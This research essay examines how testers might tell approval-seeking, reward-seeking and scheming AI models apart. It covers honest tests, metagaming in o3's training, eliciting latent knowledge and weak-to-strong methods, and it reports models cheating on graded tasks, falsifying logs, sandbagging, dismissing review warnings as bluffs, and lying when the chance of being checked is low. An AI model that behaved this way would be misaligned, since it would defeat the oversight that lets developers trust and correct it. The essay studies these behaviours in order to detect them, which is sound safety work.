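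Approval-seeking and scheming predict almost the same behavior, so separating cases do little to tell them apart. Suppose a tester considers all four accounts equally likely, and the model then gives the false answer in a case with a new kind of mistake. Say the probability of that answer is 5% under the intended goal, 30% under habits, and 90% under either approval-seeking or scheming. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the intended goal falls from 25% to 2% and that of habits falls to 14%, while approval-seeking and scheming rise to 42% each.

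The tester then asks a similar question and tells the model that experts are watching, and the model gives the true answer. Suppose the probability of this result is 95% if the model has the intended goal, 30% if it is following habits, and 90% if it is seeking approval or scheming. The probability of habits then falls to 5%, and the probabilities of approval-seeking and scheming rise to 46% each. More questions of either kind would not distinguish approval-seeking from scheming, because every result is equally likely under both.

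### Habits that don't respond to evidence

Changing the evaluator can help tell habits from approval-seeking because it tests whether the model adapts. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, nostalgebraist (2026) similarly distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes", which persist even when they have become pointless, from "flexible reward-pursuit". An example of the latter is a model that tries to break into a system, fails, and uses what it learned to try something else.

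For example, Claude Fable 5 has mannerisms that many users find annoying. It may have picked them up because an AI judge rewarded them in training. If a user explains that the mannerisms don't work on them, Fable 5 can agree and describe exactly why, but it still has great difficulty stopping. A model trying to please the user would change its style. Nostalgebraist interprets the overselling that Greenblatt described in the same way, because it also continues after the user has made their dislike clear.

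This evidence is better at ruling out a desire to please the user than a desire to please a grader. If the model expects an AI judge to score the conversation, the user's complaint may not matter to it. To rule out a desire to please the grader, a tester would also have to change what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

The same model can also have reflexes in one setting and pursue reward flexibly in another. The evaluation group METR could not give GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on its programming tasks because the model cheated so much. But nostalgebraist used Sol almost daily and could not recall it cheating. A model that pursued reward in every setting would waste a lot of time looking for nonexistent graders, and Sol didn't seem to. Nostalgebraist suggests that models recognise tasks that look likely to be scored and behave differently on them.

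Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research disputed this in the comments, arguing that models cheat fairly regularly in everyday programming and that nostalgebraist gives too much weight to personal experience. Another reader suggested that the important difference is between short tasks with frequent human guidance and long ones that a model does alone. Graded training tasks also tend to be long and unsupervised, but a tester could separate the effect of grading from the effect of long, unsupervised work by comparing such tasks with and without signs of a grader. Until somebody does this, good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence about what a model will do when it expects a score.

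### Honest tests

To distinguish approval-seeking from scheming, a tester needs a situation in which getting a high reward now would damage a long-term plan. Carlsmith, in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* (2023), describes two kinds of test that could create one. In a trap, testers try to convince a schemer that it has a real chance to escape or seize control. In an honest test, they try to get a model to reveal its motives without deceiving it. More capable models should be harder to fool, which is a reason to prefer honest tests.

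For a reward-seeker, the test could be a chance to interfere with the process that sets its reward. In Mallen's version, developers put the model in an isolated computer system, truthfully offer it full control of its weights and training there, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model will probably understand that doing so may stop the company from deploying it. A model that wants only reward in the current episode should do it anyway, since it doesn't care what happens afterwards. A schemer should refuse, because it needs to be deployed.

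Carlsmith thinks that if models took such opportunities, this would be some evidence for reward-seeking over scheming. But a shrewd schemer could work out what the developers were looking for and pretend to be a reward-seeker. This would make sense only if the schemer expected developers to deploy a known reward-seeker or to watch it less closely than a suspected schemer. The pretence therefore has drawbacks for the schemer, but it could help if companies came to see reward-seeking as the less worrying problem.

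The tester learns less from a refusal than from an acceptance, because several kinds of model could refuse. A model with the intended goal should refuse an offer that its developers plainly don't want it to accept, a model with only narrow habits may have no habit that leads it to accept, and a schemer will refuse in order to protect itself. The tester also has to make the developers' wishes clear, because otherwise an obedient model might take a generous offer as permission to accept.

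Mallen also describes "influence-seekers", which want to shape what the deployed model does and will give up reward to do so. They would refuse too, so an honest test of this kind can't separate them from schemers. They differ from schemers in that they care only about keeping their influence over the model, not about some further goal decades away.

Carlsmith suggests another honest test, aimed at schemers. Developers would give the model a secure environment with enough freedom and resources that it would rather pursue its real goal there than wait for power. This seems much harder to arrange. An isolated computer might satisfy a model that wants to solve mathematical problems, but a model that wants to control the world would have little reason to accept one.

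### Why reward-seekers might be noticeable at first

Mallen expects developers to see strong evidence of misbehaviour before reward-seekers become dangerous, partly because of honest tests. Developers can also compare a model's work with careful judgements that they kept out of training, and study earlier models and deliberately trained reward-seekers to learn the signs. A reward-seeker may also openly try to take over its reward signal, because the current episode is its only chance to get reward. A schemer would have reason to wait for a better opportunity.

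These signs would show that something was wrong, but they wouldn't necessarily identify the cause, since a schemer might cheat on tests too. The argument also applies best to a pure reward-seeker. A model that mostly seeks reward but has learned that getting caught leads to punishment may be more careful.

Honest tests can also fail because the model may not believe the offer. Suppose ordinary work would earn a reward of 60, and the offer is worth 100 if it is real and nothing if the developers step in. A reward-seeker should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be real. A sceptical reward-seeker will refuse, and so look like a schemer or an honest model. Mallen suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to trust them, but doubts that either would necessarily work.

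*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* shows that a model's beliefs about a test can be complicated. The experiment compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. The instructions conflicted with a hint that the model would get reward for answering with an odd number. A version from late in training, but before any safety training, followed the hint more often than an earlier version or the released o3, even when the hint was written in a programming language known for being extremely hard to understand.

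The model still sometimes followed the hint despite a warning in the prompt that people would review its reasoning whenever it did. In some of these cases, it decided the warning was a bluff to "scare" it. One reader argued that the experiment was in effect an honest test, and that only something close to a reward-seeker would reveal itself this way. The author disagreed, because the model often reasoned that nobody would catch it or that the developers secretly wanted it to take the hint. It had also had no safety training, so it had little reason to expect consequences for misbehaving. A schemer in that position might have followed the hint too.

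The author concluded that researchers can't yet tell whether this model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A fair test requires a model that takes the offer at face value, which this one rarely did. Nearly any prompt led it to reason at length about what the developers wanted it to think they wanted.

### The tester is another evaluator to please

A tester who knows more than the evaluator can also judge answers better, so an approval-seeker will tell the truth if it realises that the tester will judge its answer. The test therefore works only while the model expects someone less well informed to judge the answer.

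In Cotra's example, a company that sees its model, Alex, behave badly creates more situations that tempt Alex to do the same thing, gives it low reward when it gives in, and checks the result on situations held back from training. Cotra expects this to remove the bad behaviour that people can understand and test for, until Alex passes every safety test the company can devise. But Alex still gets the most reward by looking good, and once the company starts creating situations to catch it out, Alex can get more reward by estimating how likely it is to be in one.

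Suppose a model thinks there is a probability q that an informed tester will judge its answer, and otherwise a mistaken rater will. The true answer earns 1 point from the tester and nothing from the rater. The false answer earns 1 point from the rater and loses k points if the tester sees it. The true answer has the higher expected score when

q > (1 − q) − kq, or q > 1/(2 + k)

With no penalty, the model tells the truth only if it thinks the tester is more than 50% likely to be judging. A penalty of 8 points lowers that threshold to 10%. Larger penalties can make an approval-seeker honest much more of the time, but it will still lie when it thinks the chance is below 10%, and it may get better at recognising those situations.

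A model trained on the failures that a test finds may learn to tell the truth even when the evaluator is wrong. Or it may learn that some evaluators know more than it had assumed, and that they tend to ask certain kinds of question. Either lesson will fix those failures and improve the model's answers to similar held-out questions. To tell which lesson the model learned, the tester would need to ask about a new kind of mistake in a way that doesn't resemble the earlier tests.

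Models reason about how people assess them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task as the prompt describes it. They found that during a part of o3's training that was aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This wasn't just because the model wrote more, since metagaming also increased on a task where the length of its reasoning stayed about the same.

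The increase depended on what the model stood to lose. One test's prompt included a warning that a score above a certain level would stop the company from deploying the model. With this prompt, the model reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation over training. This reasoning didn't increase in a reversed version, where a score below that level would block deployment. Metagaming also didn't reliably make the model behave better. On many of the alignment tests, the model misbehaved as often as before or more often.

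OpenAI then gave o3 safety training before releasing it, with mixed effects. On an impossible programming task, which tests whether a model will falsely claim to have finished, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the test where high scores would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share of runs with misaligned actions, such as deliberately doing badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that when a model guesses wrong about what earns reward, correcting the guess may be easier than acquiring the intended motives.

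The most encouraging result came from a third test, in which a model under pressure to avoid penalties can falsify a log. Falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to consider its assessors without writing about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell these possibilities apart. Training a model not to write such thoughts would not show which had happened, because it could teach the model to hide them.

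Training on honest tests could have the same effect. Mallen warns that a reward-seeker that loses reward for accepting the offer may learn that such offers aren't honest. The same training could favour schemers and influence-seekers, which would have refused from the start. If a company leaves the failures out of training, it keeps a working test, but Mallen points out that it may then have to choose between deploying a model it knows is misaligned and falling behind its rivals.

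## When no human knows better than the model

A test built on evaluators' mistakes works only while somebody can recognise those mistakes. As models become more capable, evaluators make more mistakes and testers recognise a smaller share of them. Suppose evaluators are wrong about 30 of 1,000 questions and the tester can spot 27 of those errors. On harder work, the evaluators are wrong about 200 questions and the tester can spot 20. The test still has almost as many usable questions, but it now can't cover 180 of the mistakes, up from 3. A model that can tell which mistakes people might catch could answer those 20 questions honestly and still win approval by exploiting the other 180 mistakes.

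### When the model disagrees with the answer key

When physicists disagree with a model, the mistake is now often theirs. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

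Older benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, only 4 of the 152 cases were real mistakes by the model. The rest were marked wrong because of faulty questions, answer keys or graders. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same value written as √6P/18.

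As a model improves, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the disagreements between them. Suppose the key is right on 95% of questions and the model on 80%, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on 24% of the questions, and the key alone will be wrong in a sixth of those disagreements. If the model improves to 99%, they will disagree on about 6% of the questions, and the key alone will be wrong in about five sixths of those disagreements. The key's accuracy hasn't changed, but a tester who still trusts it will usually be wrong to blame the model when they disagree.

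Reviewing disagreements between the model and the answer key helps, but it misses mistakes that the two share. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so if Sol had learned a specialist's error from the specialist's own papers, the review would have missed it.

Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem whose writer had a different kind of advantage. The problem gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. The writer had started from the equation, and so knew the answer without solving the problem. The solution also involves some play on the wording, so the failure is weak evidence about Astra's ability in physics. But it suggests that people who can't reason better than a model may still have information it lacks, because they set up the situation themselves.

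### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores how far such advantages can go by imagining an AI that operates a building full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. The AI's predictor takes a camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge only the video. One sequence might stop a thief, while another might let the thief leave a fake diamond or hack the camera, and the videos could look identical.

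To predict that a hacked camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to take the hacking into account, so the information people need is somewhere inside the network. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can label the right answers only in situations they understand, so the reporter has to generalise to situations they don't.

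Two very different reporters would fit the labels. Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the video, a the actions and q the question:

Direct translator: answer = T(q, z)

Human simulator: answer = H(q, v, a)

The direct translator translates the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the building. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Where people judge correctly, the translator and the simulator give the same answer, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. When the thief has left a convincing fake, the translator answers "no" to whether the diamond is in the building, and the simulator answers "yes".

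The human simulator behaves like an approval-seeker, although it doesn't need to want anything. If people mislabel some training cases, the simulator even scores better than the translator, because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside because they think the problem is serious even with perfect labels. They consider it unclear whether training would produce the simulator or the translator.

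### Labels from people who know more

Their first proposal resembles sandwiching because someone better informed than the observer supplies the labels. A trusted person operates the building, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer will get this case wrong, while the direct translator will get it right.

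But training could produce a simulator that reasons better than the observer. It could check for all 100 weaknesses and so recognise whatever the operator did. It would be wrong only when the predictor had missed what the operator did, and then the direct translator would be wrong too, so the new labels would no longer favour the translator. If the AI later exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows, this simulator would report that the diamond was safe. Cotra's series of ever-older schoolchildren as judges has the same problem.

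Paul Christiano has pointed out a possible gap in this counterexample. Even an excellent simulator can't make every inference, because some would take an impractical amount of computation. The direct translator might do better on those, since it can reuse work the predictor has already done. Training data with such cases would then favour honesty. Turning this into a method would require a way to produce arbitrarily hard inference problems. The predictor would also need to have solved those problems anyway, because otherwise the translator would have nothing to translate.

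Another proposal is to use AI assistants to teach people what the predictor knows. One way to train such assistants is debate, in which models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Even if the assistants are honest and work as well as possible, Christiano and colleagues see a problem, because a network may need much less training to predict something than to explain it. A network that predicts how a protein folds, for example, might need far less training than one that can also explain why. The researchers want a method that adds little to the training the original AI needs, and within that limit the predictor could know things that its human operators never learn.

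People could instead adopt the predictor's own model of the world, or the best one a computer search could find. This might give them excellent predictions, but in terms they don't recognise. A model that tracks only particles has no variable for "diamond", so somebody would still have to work out which patterns of particles count as a diamond.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that better labels aren't enough, and that training must also favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the labels equally well. In early 2022, their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, invited proposals for doing this. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes. *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to the main families of proposals, including those that won prizes.

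In one prize-winning idea, a thief blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking half as long each time, until the movement is too quick for the camera to catch. The direct translator gives much the same answer each time, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. But the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where a small change inside the network, such as adding the word "not", can represent a large change in the world. The direct translator's answers could then change more abruptly than the human simulator's.

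These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but they don't show how often it would. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a proposal as soon as it can describe one plausible situation in which the proposal fails, because it seeks methods that will work for models far more capable than any that can be tested now. A tester who needs only some evidence about a present-day model can use a method that would fail in some situations. The thief's screen could serve as a test, because the tester stages the theft and knows where the diamond is. A report that changed just when people could no longer see the screen move would be good evidence of a human simulator.

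### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Experiments can show how models usually generalise, but only on questions that somebody can mark. Researchers therefore hide the correct answers during training and use them to score the result. The main approaches make different assumptions about errors in the labels:

| Approach | Where the labels come from | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong | A weaker model, which is often wrong | The stronger model finds the truth easier to learn than the errors |
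| Easy-to-hard | People, on questions they can judge reliably | The labels are right, and the model learns "correct" rather than "looks correct to people" |
| Unsupervised | The model itself | The model finds no other way of sorting the answers more natural than true and false |

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models to stand in for human evaluators. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see what it could do at its best. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

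(student − supervisor) / (best − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the best version 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was comparable to GPT-2. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the figure to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but more than 40% when the two models were closer in size.

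Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to the training of real assistants. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), similarly traces the limits to the quality of the supervisor and to training the student too hard on the supervisor's labels.

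Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors on the language tasks, but Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be much easier to copy. A large model has read an enormous amount of text by people and can predict what they will think, whereas it has no particular reason to have learned how a small model goes wrong. The experiment therefore leaves out much of what makes approval-seeking likely.

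Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tried the easy-to-hard approach in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained reward models to pick the response that better followed an instruction, then tested them on different kinds of instruction, using 69 pairs of training and test sets. Many of the results looked excellent. For example, a model trained only on Python programming picked the right answer to American history questions 84% of the time.

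The researchers then wrote examples to find out what the models had learned. When an instruction included an offer of $100 for disobeying it, reward models often preferred the disobedient response. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and favoured common human misconceptions. The models seemed to judge whether a response resembled something a person might write on the internet. The main reward model averaged 66% accuracy across the test sets, but it agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that chose the response with more predictable text.

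Larger models did better on the ordinary tests but not on the ones written to expose such failures. Even the best technique did no better than chance, or barely better, on 6 of the 15 hardest pairs. Clymer and colleagues also point out that a model could succeed at every one of their tasks by imitating human judgement, so even a perfect score would not have ruled out a human simulator.

Both experiments are now three years old, and later researchers have tried to do without outside labels altogether. Jiaxin Wen, who led the earlier experiment on models that mislead their evaluators, also led one of these attempts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), gave a pretrained model a set of claims and searched for the true-or-false labels that made the most sense together. A set of labels D gets the score

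U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labeling both "5 + 5 = 8" and "5 + 5 = 10" as true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

On school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions, this method worked as well as training on the correct answers. It also worked where people are poor judges. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the trained model identified the man's 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. A reward model trained this way scored 75.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. The assistant trained with it won 60% of its comparisons with an assistant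 trained on human preferences. Another reward model judged those comparisons, so the 60% is better evidence that the assistant's answers win approval than that they are true.

The method finds whatever distinction is most natural to the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing, which is reasonable because the model had no information about the preference. More worryingly, some other distinction, such as whether people believe a claim, may be more natural to the model than truth.

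Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They applied both unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods to pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, with one right and one wrong solution in each pair. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. The researchers also asked which public statements about politics were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

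Unrepresentative data also caused problems. In one test, the methods had to rank malicious computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones, but at least 99% of the commands in the training set were safe. The unsupervised methods ranked a malicious command above a safe one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method trained on easy labelled examples from another subject reached 87% with the larger of two models but only 67% with the smaller. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

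Canavan and colleagues used models with 8 and 70 billion weights that answered without reasoning first. They tested a method related to Wen and colleagues' search that takes less compute, but not the weak-to-strong methods of Burns and colleagues. No method was reliable on any of the three problems, and combining methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues also warn that nobody would notice such a failure in real use. A company that used one of these methods to judge work people can't check would have no correct answers to compare against, so it couldn't tell that the method had started tracking somebody's opinion.

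### Verdicts without a wiser person

Some subjects don't need a wiser person. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's Claude. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could have read it in a day, but the Lean community certified it the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met:

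1. Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. The code compiled, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proved was exactly the vetted statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

Only the vetting requires mathematical judgement, and the statement is far shorter than the proof. If a model's evaluator is a program like this, the model can win its approval only by producing a valid proof. An approval-seeker and a model with the intended goal will both try to produce one, so for that task it doesn't matter which one the developers have.

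Separating cases can still arise when somebody translates a question into Lean. The Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Lean's mathematical library, but a new theorem needs a new formal statement. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, it could leave a difficult case out of the statement or add a convenient assumption, and the checker would accept the proof. A person would have to notice that the theorem was not the one they had asked for.

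Outside mathematics, work is harder to check completely. Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, but often too late. The physics problems of Chandra and colleagues have numerical answers that are hard to guess, so a program can mark the answers, but it can't tell whether the reasoning was sound. The researchers also stress that such calculations come late in research, after somebody has chosen a theory, a question worth asking and a way to make it precise. In their experience, current agents lack physicists' taste in problems and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when they get stuck. They describe this as an impression they couldn't quantify, and that difficulty also makes research judgement hard to test.

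Detailed rubrics can make open-ended work easier to mark, but a rubric contains only what its author thought of. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), researchers applied their rubrics to papers and reports that the task authors had supplied as reference material. Many scored 100%, but one original paper scored 50%, while a report written for the same task scored 92%. Some reference material also failed a requirement that the rubric treated as essential. A published paper may have lost marks because it had a different purpose from the task. Even so, a model trained on such a rubric would learn to satisfy its requirements, which may not be the same as doing good physics.

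Business strategy and philosophical argument are harder still to evaluate. If a company follows a model's plan and does well, nobody knows how it would have done with another plan. Experts can agree that an argument contains no obvious mistake and still disagree about whether it is good. People can usually check some parts of this work, such as the sums and quotations, but an approval-seeker has every reason to get those right. Its accuracy on them would therefore be poor evidence about the judgements the work depends on.

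### Help from other models

Evaluators can also use AI to judge AI. A critic model might list the faults in an answer, or two models might debate it. The hope is that people can recognise a fault once it is pointed out, even if they would never have found it themselves. The corrected physics solutions support this. Specialists had missed errors in their own work, but they could find and acknowledge them once Astra's answers showed them where to look.

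Those specialists were checking definite calculations in their own fields and presumably had plenty of time. Ordinary evaluators benefit less reliably. In Bowman and colleagues' study, an unreliable chatbot helped participants, but in Recchia and colleagues' study, arguments for both possible answers did not help overall. The second study is closer to debate, and it gives little reason to expect that hearing both sides will be enough.

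Wu and Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often give in when argued with and miss cheating that nobody told them to look for. AI reviewers also tend to miss the same things. If two independent reviewers each catch 80% of serious faults, only 4% get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same faults, 20% still get through, and the evaluator is more confident than with one reviewer.

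Training a critic can also repeat the original problem. If people reward the critic for criticisms they find convincing, it may learn to raise plausible objections instead of correct ones, and to leave out real faults that people would doubt. A tester can measure this by planting known faults in good work and counting how many the critic finds and how many it reports that aren't there. A good score may not carry over to faults that nobody understands.

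AI assistance therefore extends testing furthest where people or programs can confirm what the assistant found, such as a bug, a contradiction or a wrong step in a calculation. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Rubinstein (2026) describes both a case like this and a harder one. In the easier case, Rubinstein used Claude Code to run a separate check of the Lean proof. Claude's goal hardly matters here, because the verdict came from programs that anyone can run again.

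Rubinstein also wrote a guide to the proof with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other claims, none of which it proves outright. No program can certify that such a guide explains the proof correctly, so readers have to judge that for themselves, and a wrong explanation could be just as convincing as a right one.
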